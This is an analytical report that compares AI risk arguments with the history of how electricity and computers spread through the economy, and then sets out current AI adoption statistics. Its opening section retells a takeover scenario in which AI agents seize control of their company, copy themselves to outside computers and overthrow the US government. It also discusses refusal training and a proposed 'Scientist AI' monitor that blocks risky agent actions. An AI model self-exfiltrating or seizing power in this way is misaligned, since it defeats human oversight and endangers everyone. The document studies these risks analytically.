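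Christiano has also put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If both estimates rest on the same assumptions, he thinks such a system probably wouldn't try to take over that year, or would fail.

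His scenario depends on computers and networks being widespread, which happened long ago, but not on AI being widespread. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) retells how a large group of agents inside an AI company first gains control of the company. The agents then copy themselves to outside computers, take over infrastructure connected to the internet, and finally overthrow the American government. Christiano argues in the interview with Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling.

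Narayanan and Kapoor object to numbers of this kind. Forecasters have no set of similar past events or precise model from which to calculate them, so the numbers are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. That is a fair reason not to treat the coin-flip estimate as a measurement, but it also rules out confident claims that the risk is tiny. Christiano's warning has some weight as testimony because he has inside knowledge of the field and wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. Such a pause would not obviously benefit the company on whose board he sits.

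Geoffrey Hinton also spoke, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes both men's messages as chilling. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists shows that eminent researchers can be badly wrong. Liability and the variety of real cases helped keep radiologists in work. Liability wouldn't restrain an agent inside the company that made it, but the variety of real cases could also cause an agent attempting a takeover to make mistakes.

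### Misuse and accidents

Some risks depend neither on wide diffusion nor on AI with goals of its own. The simplest is that a person uses AI to do harm:

1. AI makes some kind of attack easier or cheaper.
2. People who want to carry out such an attack can get hold of the AI.
3. Defences do not improve enough to make up for it.
4. Therefore, attacks do more damage.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson finds that the view of AI as a normal technology fits much of the economic evidence so far, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their 2026 reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow diffusion is no reason to worry less about these attacks, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They base their case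 for optimism about misuse on the balance between attack and defence.

Suppose, for example, that criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into company networks and 1 per cent succeed, which gives 10 break-ins. If AI makes attempts so cheap that criminals make 5,000, there will be 50 break-ins unless defences improve. To get back to 10, defenders have to cut the success rate to 0.2 per cent. The same AI models can help them by finding weaknesses before attackers do.

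Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of software security encouraging. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. These became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

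Those organisations are also slow to adopt new technology. An attacker can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital has to find money, staff and a time when it can safely switch its systems off for repairs. Slow diffusion gives people time to adjust in the argument about jobs, but it can make misuse worse because it mostly delays the defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so keeping the newest models from attackers would give defenders little extra time. Many defences already exist, such as quick repairs, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws, but they help only the organisations that use them.

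The balance between attackers and defenders is harder to judge in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that no text fully conveys. Governments can intervene at those points, for example by requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders. But a software company can send a repair to millions of machines within days, and nobody can do that for human bodies, so defenders may not have the advantage in biology even if they have it in computing.

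In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training models to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the fraud lies in how the attacker combines many innocent-looking steps. This is less true of an agent that runs the whole operation, since it handles the victims' details, the false website and the stolen passwords together. But an attacker could divide the work among several agents, so refusals would slow some attackers without stopping determined ones.

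Agents make misuse easier, but the misuse argument holds without them, and it doesn't require an AI system to have goals of its own. One form of misuse, a coup by a small group with a powerful unreleased system, would require a great deal of general agency, because the AI would have to do the work of many skilled people. It would also require the system to obey the group.

Accidents can happen without diffusion or agency. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure partly to the tool's development, when one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such a tool can harm patients in the first hospital that relies on it, and wider adoption increases the number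 harmed.

### AI without goals

If a takeover requires agency, an obvious policy is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues proposed a design for this, called Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The system would not act in the world or try to please the person asking. Bengio and his colleagues want researchers to use it for science, including AI safety research, and as a check on agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that chance was too high.

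Carlsmith gives several reasons to think that people could manage with less agentic AI systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and the danger gives developers a reason to look for alternatives. Mostly because of such possibilities, Carlsmith gave a 20 per cent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build power-aware planners. But planning is useful, it may be the easiest thing to produce with current training methods, and it may appear as a by-product as systems become more sophisticated. Customers' preference for systems that finish the job is another reason to build systems that plan.

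On Carlsmith's definition, a system that only answers questions can still be an agent if it chooses its answers to bring about some outcome. Bengio's design therefore depends on a training method that rewards accurate explanations, regardless of what people do with the answers. It is not known whether such a method would still work for very capable systems.

Even if it did, other people could turn the result into an agent. A program could ask the system which step is most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. Whoever wrote the program would choose the goal, which is safer than a goal nobody chose, but a long enough series of steps could still include gaining power along the way. A ban on agents would have to cover these surrounding programs as well as the models. It would also have to apply to competitors, because a company that gave up agents on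 its own would lose customers to one that didn't.

Using Scientist AI as a check on other people's agents avoids part of that difficulty, since a company could add it and keep its agents. Narayanan and Kapoor might also support this kind of research. They recommend work on designs that are less likely to exploit flaws in their instructions, although they consider catastrophe from such flaws speculative.

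Non-agentic AI would leave most of the other risks unchanged. A system that only answered questions could still push down wages, and unless someone restricted its answers, it could give a poisoner the same information it gives a pharmacist.

### The risk arguments side by side

In the table, "no" means that the conclusion can follow without the premise, even if the premise would make the harm more likely or more severe. "Conflicting goals" means that AI systems pursue aims that the people responsible for them did not intend.

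| Risk argument | Wide diffusion of AI | General agency | Conflicting goals | Other main premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers lose much of their income | Yes | No | No | AI works without a person, and new work at similar pay is scarce |
| An elite no longer needs other people | Only in taxed work, government and armies | In part, to replace officials and soldiers | No | A small group commands the AI and uses its position |
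| Many small harms end in collapse | Yes | No | No | Damage outpaces repair, and a large shock follows |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, with very intensive use | Yes, across the systems taken together | No | Votes, property and regulation fail to protect people |
| Entrenched bias and polluted information | Yes | No | No | Organisations gain from harmful uses, and rules are weak |
| AI takeover | No | Yes, with strategic awareness | Yes | The systems can prevail, and people fail to correct them in time |
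| Coup by a small group using AI | No | Yes, to a large degree | No | The AI obeys, and the group has access to weapons or infrastructure |
| Cyberattacks and biological attacks by people | No | No | No | Attackers can get the AI, and it helps them more than it helps defenders |
| Accidents in critical uses | No | No | No | People rely on a system whose faults their tests have missed |

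## How long did electricity and computers take to change the economy, and why?

Several of these arguments rely on AI spreading widely, so how soon the harm could arrive depends on how long that takes. Electricity and computers are the usual precedents for estimating this. American factories first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Large computers were in use by 1952, but productivity growth across the American economy did not pick up until about 1995. Motors and computers became better and cheaper during those decades, but complementary investment was slower. This investment includes the new layouts, processes, skills and software needed to make a technology productive.

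### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts and pulleys connected these line shafts to the machines below. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. Belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

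Owners electrified this system step by step. At first they replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which was called electric line shaft drive. One motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Printers and clothing makers were among the early buyers because they needed clean rooms and steady speeds. Steam was still cheaper in 1891 for plants that used a lot of power.

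In the 1890s, factories began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. One department could now work at night without turning the shafts in all the others, and managers could put related machines together. When a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, sought bids in 1893, two manufacturers proposed large motors to turn its line shafts. General Electric won with the most expensive bid, which proposed seventeen smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving its own group of machines.

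Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Engineers argued about it from 1895, and by 1904 most expected it to become the standard choice for large tools. It became the most common form of electric drive only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

The table sets electricity's share of the power that drove factory machines beside two productivity indexes that Devine reproduces.

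| Year | Electric motors' share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of horsepower grew slightly more between 1909 and 1919 than in the following decade. But output per hour rose by only 12 per cent in the first decade, against 72 per cent in the second, and output per unit of capital fell before rising by half. The share of horsepower is therefore a poor guide to the benefit, because a motor that turns an old line shaft counts the same as one built into a lathe.

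### Why early adopters gained little

Electric motors were first sold as a way to save coal, which was a small expense. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Fuel made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was only 0.75 per cent of those costs. Devine puts the whole cost of driving the machines, including equipment and maintenance, at probably about 5 per cent of production costs, so changing the power supply could do little for a factory if everything else stayed the same.

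The larger gains came from removing the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could move loads through space that belts had filled, and workers had better light and cleaner air. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a firm could extend a building without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. Enthusiasts probably wrote more of these reports than disappointed owners, but even half the reported gain would have far exceeded the savings on coal.

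Factories still had reasons to wait. Unit drive required much more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much. Ten machines that each need 5 horsepower at full load need 50 horsepower of separate motors, but one shared 10-horsepower motor may be enough if they rarely run near full load at the same time. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

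Cheap power from utilities also arrived late. In 1909, 64 per cent of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity generated on site. Utilities then grew quickly, helped by the steam turbine, and by 1919 they powered 57 per cent of factories' motor capacity. Small firms that could never have afforded a power plant began using electricity. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model predicts this sort of delay, because toolmakers, utilities and factory owners each had less reason to invest until the others did. Some utilities tried to get manufacturers to invest sooner. In 1905, Detroit Edison announced that it would lend them motors and do the engineering work for free.

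The old factories also still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, think this was the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Suppose a shaft-driven factory can make a product for $90 in wages and materials, an electric one can make it for $75, and paying for a new building of either kind adds $20. A new entrant would build the electric factory, because its total cost is $95 instead of $110. But an owner who has already paid for a shaft-driven factory would keep it, because the product costs $90 to make there and $95 in a new electric one. Even if owners understand the electric design and are willing to adopt it, it spreads only as fast as old buildings wear out or demand grows. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that used an electric motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

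### The surge of the 1920s

Economists often measure efficiency by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of less than 1 per cent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Such a broad improvement suggests a common cause, since isolated inventions would have helped only a few industries. Industries that electrified more of their power also tended to get more output from their capital.

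Electrification coincided with other changes. More than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States before 1914, until the war and then new laws stopped them. Relative to general prices, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. They also copied Henry Ford's assembly line, and many firms were building new plants anyway because conditions for investment were good. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these developments with electrification, and don't claim to know how large it would have been with electricity alone.

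A technology can spread faster in one country than in another and still raise productivity less, as electricity did in Britain compared with the United States. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well behind the United States, but its factories had caught up in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s. A country that adopts a technology later can avoid the earlier adopter's mistakes. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the First World War, but the American improvement was far larger. To explain the difference, David and Wright point to American managers' long experience of high wages and to a supply of high-school graduates who could learn new routines. British apprenticeships were meanwhile declining, with no good replacement.

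### Solow's remark and the computer boom

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Three years later, Paul David responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* by comparing computers with electricity. HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* retells his argument: light bulbs were available by 1879, but a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. It would have been a mistake to give up on electricity then, and by the same reasoning it was too soon to give up on computers.

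Later figures supported this. David and Wright cite estimates of computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. That share was well under 2 per cent in 1979, even counting other office machinery, about 5 per cent in 1985 and nearly 14 per cent in 1990. So when Solow was writing, computers had spread roughly as far as electric motors had in factories at the start of the twentieth century.

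The improvement came in the mid-1990s. Economists estimate how much of it was due to computers by growth accounting, which splits growth in output per hour into parts:

growth in output per hour = (computers' share of income × growth in computers per hour worked) + (other capital's share of income × its growth per hour worked) + the effect of better-skilled workers + growth in total factor productivity.

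For example, if computers earn 4 per cent of national income and the stock of them per hour worked grows by 20 per cent in a year, they add 0.8 percentage points. The industries that make computers and chips contribute as well, through their own gains in efficiency. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel added the two contributions together in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). Their estimates for American business outside farming were roughly these:

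| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Part due to information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.6 points |

Information technology accounts for about half of the acceleration and more than half of the slowdown that followed. The method assumes that a computer adds as much to output as it earns for its owner. It shows when the gains arrived, but not whether firms had to reorganise first.

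The boom lasted about ten years, but the surge of the 1920s began a period of high growth that David and Wright trace into the 1970s. The design of the personal computer may explain part of the difference. David and Wright suggest that its designers valued a machine that could do anything, so each business had to adapt it to particular jobs. An electric motor improves a lathe as soon as it is installed, while an office computer may only give a clerk a new way to type.

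### The two eras side by side

Jovanovic and Rousseau compare electricity with information technology by starting each era in the year when the technology reached a 1 per cent share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Electricity's spread through industry levelled off after about 35 years, while computers were still spreading when the data ended, 32 years after 1971.

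Electricity also spread more evenly across industries than computers did. Nearly every branch of manufacturing adopted it over the same few decades. Computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of the capital in a few industries by 1975, while some others bought hardly any until after 1985. Households adopted the two technologies at similar speeds. The cost of wires delayed electricity on farms, and personal computers spread slowly because people had to learn to use them.

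The computer's slow start is surprising because its price fell much faster than electricity's. Relative to consumer prices overall, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. But a rapid fall in price can give firms a reason to delay. Suppose a computer system costs $10,000 today and $7,000 next year, and would save a firm $2,000 in the meantime. The firm does better to wait, and a year later it may face the same choice again. The purchase price also excludes the cost of the further invention needed to adapt the business. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that adoption depends on both this cost and the particular benefits each technology brings, so two technologies that require equally difficult reorganisations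 can still spread at different speeds.

In both eras productivity growth was at first lower than in the decades just before, while patents and stock-market listings of new companies rose. The rise in listings fits the example of the two factory owners, since a new company has no old building to protect. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports something similar in American payrolls. Between 1982 and 1998, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost almost a million. By 1998 firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of workers on payrolls.

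This evidence about computers is weaker than it looks, because new firms supply much of the net growth in jobs in ordinary times too. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, have no computer-free economy to compare with. Their comparison of industries shows that existing firms fell behind in the early 1980s in the industries most exposed to automation, but the estimates of new firms' later gains are too imprecise to be sure of. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's data, industries with more new listings tended to use more of the new technology, but the link was not statistically significant in either era.

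### How unmeasured investment bends the statistics

Complementary investment takes time and can also distort productivity figures. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* points out that a new technology may even seem to hurt productivity at first, because firms are investing in learning that doesn't yet raise output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formalised this in *The Productivity J-Curve*. IWB (2019), in *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies*, quotes their view that realising a general-purpose technology's potential takes "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments".

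Statisticians count a machine that a firm buys as investment, which is part of the economy's output. But when a firm pays its own staff to redesign a process or train their colleagues, statisticians mostly see wages and no product. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work instead. Then all ten return to making goods, and the new process lets every worker make 1.1 units a year.

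| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker if the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the second year, though the workers are as productive as before and some of them are developing a better process. In the fourth year it rises by 22 per cent, although the true gain is 10 per cent. On a graph, the dip and the later rise to a higher level form a J.

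Total factor productivity figures have a further distortion. By the fourth year the firm owns know-how that took 20 units of work to build. If capital normally earns 15 per cent a year, 3 of the 10 extra units are the return on that investment, just as they would be if the firm had bought a machine for 20. Official statisticians don't count the know-how as capital, so they attribute all 10 units to greater efficiency.

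These errors in growth occur only when the amount of hidden work changes. If the firm kept ten people on redesign permanently, the statistics would understate its output every year, but the measured growth rate would be correct.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the hidden investment that went with computers and software in the United States. With it included, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level. They inferred the investment from the stock market, where investors pay more for companies with a lot of computers and software than the equipment would cost. Some of that premium presumably reflects know-how, but some could reflect market power, since a company that can overcharge its customers is worth more to its shareholders whether or not it has reorganised anything.

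The J-curve can't explain the whole productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that the decline started more than a decade before 1971, when computers had reached few industries. Enthusiasts can also abuse the theory by always asking for more time, because during the dip a technology that will pay off later looks just like one that never will. Firms that have finished reorganising are a better test of whether a technology pays off than national averages. Crocker's factory owners could report higher output in 1901, almost twenty years before the effect appeared in manufacturing as a whole.

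### Arrival and use in other countries

The history of American electrification covers only one leading country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

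This lag runs from a technology's invention, anywhere, to its first adoption in a given country. The factory story describes a different lag, from first use to measurable effect within the leading country, which was the 40 years between the first electric drive in a factory and the surge of the 1920s. Quoting "45 years" as the time a technology takes to transform an economy confuses the two. Most of the countries in that average were also followers, which adopted technologies later than the leader.

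A country can also adopt a technology but use little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri estimated both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies. Intensity is how much of a technology a country uses once it has it. On a graph of a country's electricity use over time, a late start moves the curve to the right, and light use moves it down. Comin and Mestieri used this difference in the curve's shape to estimate the two separately.

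They found that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries in adoption lags had shrunk, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. The average lag was about 120 years for steam and motor ships and less than ten for the internet. Poor countries now receive a new technology soon after rich ones but go on using much less of it, and this accounts for much of the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century. Counting the countries that have adopted a technology would miss this difference, because a country would count as an adopter of computers even if only one in a hundred of its clinics had one.

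The shorter lags may be understated because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could not have a measured lag of more than 20 years, and any country that adopted it after 2003 would be missing from the average. The lags are also estimates from a model of how technologies spread, since nobody recorded the first use of every technology in every country. Still, the fall from more than a century to less than a decade is too large to come from these problems alone.

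### Electricity in the armed forces

Armies and navies have an unusually strong reason to adopt new technology, since the penalty for falling behind can be defeat. If organisational delay were only a matter of weak incentives, they should have electrified quickly. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, find that they did not. These are their dates for two uses of electricity:

| Use | First military capability | First use in war | Wide use |
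|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | British fleet, 1900 | 1904–05 | British navy, a patchy global network by 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with very poor results | German air force, 1938 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half of the British battle fleet by 1914 |
| Electric firing in armies | American miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam, 1960s | 1960s |

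The physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Radar, which relies on those waves reflecting off objects, became important only in the Second World War.

Concerns about authority caused some of the delay. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to work it fully into its operations. A captain at sea had always been out of reach of orders, and senior officers saw that radio would end this. Full adoption required a world war, several acts of Congress and orders from the president.

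Military writers also struggled to guess what electricity would be good for. They predicted rays that would destroy armies at a distance, while most of the gains came from communications, searchlights and the control of guns. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

An armed force could not make good use of electricity through its own effort alone, because it also needed a civilian electrical industry. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. German officers could read detailed Russian marching orders, and Germany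 took about 100,000 prisoners.

Ding and Dafoe compare this with submarines, which they do not count as a general-purpose technology. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, because they required a narrower set of skills. Submarines also spread quickly. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913.

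The dates in the table are less precise than they appear. Ding and Dafoe link the electric firing of guns to a motor invented in 1886, but they also say the British navy was firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, more than a decade before. The minigun, a rapid-firing weapon with an electric motor, is an odd marker of the electrification of armies, which had already used field telephones for decades. Radio and naval gunnery are better evidence that electricity was slow to change militaries.

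Some uses mattered much sooner than the general pattern suggests. An efficient telegraph service helped the Prussian army mobilise quickly and win in 1870, and during the First World War the British read German codes and jammed German signals. These successes required only a few skilled people with the right equipment, not the electrification of the whole army or navy, so they more closely resemble the harms that don't require wide diffusion.

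### How much two cases can prove

Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from electricity and computing, and even for these two the length of the lag depends on the starting date. The surge in manufacturing productivity began in about 1919, which was 36 years after electricity first drove machines in a factory, 25 years after Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date of 1894, and only about five years after utilities began to supply cheap power on a large scale. For computers, productivity growth accelerated in 1995, which was 43 years after a mainframe was used to predict the result of the 1952 presidential election and 24 years after Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date of 1971.

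Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule gives nearly identical lags of 25 and 24 years, but it measures electricity by its share of horsepower and computers by their share of the capital stock, and there is no reason why 1 per cent of each should mark the same stage. The rule also counts only from when a technology has begun to spread, so it leaves out the earlier years when hardly anybody wanted it.

The choice of cases biases the evidence in two ways. Historians study electricity because it succeeded, so the record contains few technologies that firms spent decades reorganising around without benefit, and an eventual gain looks more certain than it was. The usual examples are also famous for the upheaval they caused, which makes long delays look more universal than they are. Nobody has assembled a fair sample. It would need to include failures as well as technologies that caused little disruption,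 such as the laser, which Bekar and colleagues classify as general-purpose.

Even electricity's effect on productivity is open to dispute. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared manufacturing in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, and questioned whether electrification raised productivity in general. Ding and Dafoe prefer later work that measures adoption by patents and finds a general boost. This is not a strong reply, because patents did badly as a test of whether electricity was a general-purpose technology at all. The better evidence is that American industries that electrified more also got more from their capital, though this correlation comes from one country in a decade of rising wages and may have other causes.

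Writing in 1999, during the computer boom, David and Wright thought the history of the dynamo justified patience with computers. But they didn't think anyone could use it to predict whether productivity would surge, or when, because that depended on business and policy decisions that nobody had made yet. In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau expected growth to be faster in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s, while the economist Robert Gordon doubted that computers would ever match electricity. Productivity growth was already slowing when Jovanovic and Rousseau's paper appeared, and from 2004 to 2012 it ran at little more than half the rate of the 1950s and 1960s.

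## How fast is AI spreading by the same measures?

Workers are adopting AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, but they still use it for a small share of their working hours, and its effect on national productivity is hard to detect. AI's spread can look fast or slow compared with that of electricity and computers, depending on whether one measures adoption, hours of use or productivity.

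A survey in August 2024 made the comparison possible. Three economists asked American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. One of them, David Deming, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they had used the official survey questions about personal computers and the internet, but asked about generative AI instead. They found that 39.4 per cent of adults used it, which is where the often-quoted figure of 40 per cent comes from.

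The same survey implied that AI helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Narayanan showed the two figures together in slides for a World Bank conference, under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed". He also included a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI raised output by a quarter in each of those hours.

### People who use it

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) first judged in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In the 2026 journal version, they raise their estimate of the share of adults using generative AI in late 2024 from nearly 40 per cent to 45 per cent, and find that AI spread at work faster than the computer.

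The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of adults used generative AI in the latest survey wave, in May 2026, up from a revised 45 per cent in August 2024. The share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent. Using the original August 2024 estimate of 39.4 per cent instead of the revised one would overstate the growth among adults by about a third.

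Estimates of AI adoption depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 American workers in autumn 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that nearly half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and 12 per cent every day.

### Firms that use it

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. Up to that point the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3 per cent. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The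 new question accounts for about half of the apparent rise between late 2025 and October 2026.

The survey's wording changed again on 19 October, when it began asking about "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order required federal agencies to use (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). More businesses then answered that they did not know whether they used it (IBTimes UK, 2026, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The early October figure is therefore the last that can safely be compared with those from the preceding eleven months.

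Other sources give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, whose software handles business spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
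| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | An American business with employees used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A business in Ramp's American sample paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | A respondent says their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

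These numbers are compatible because they cover different populations. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of American firms, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as the share of "all businesses". Payment records also omit free tools and include unused subscriptions.

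Only a quarter of businesses use AI, compared with 45 per cent of workers, largely because most businesses are small and most AI users work at larger ones. By October, about 41 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18 per cent of firms and 41 per cent of workers used AI at the end of 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the 18 per cent rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees, which closes more than half of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from employees who use AI without the knowledge of whoever answers the survey for their firm.

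### How many users become few hours

According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 45 of every 100 workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but only 39 had done so in the past week. Workers used AI for 6.3 per cent of all work hours, including those of non-users. If all 100 worked 40-hour weeks, that would be 252 of 4,000 hours, or an average of about 6.4 hours out of 40 for each of the 39 who used it that week.

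Workers also estimated how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. By their estimates, AI saved time equal to 2.2 per cent of all hours, or 87 of the 4,000, which is about 20 minutes for each hour they worked with it.

The AI-assisted share of work hours was 4.1 per cent in late 2024. The original estimate, from the August survey, was 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. Only a few months separate the two figures, so a change of method probably explains part of the difference. Since then, most of the growth has come from additional users. The share of workers who had used AI in the past week grew by almost 40 per cent, while weekly hours per recent user rose only from roughly 6 to 6.4. But newer users may use AI less than experienced ones, which would hide heavier use among people who started earlier.

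AI use is also spread thinly across individual tasks. In the full paper, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation, and asked which they performed and which AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of workers using it for a given task exceeds half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks, and never exceeds 70 per cent. Among people who read documents to gather technical information, 61 per cent use AI for it, while nobody reported using it to drive a truck.

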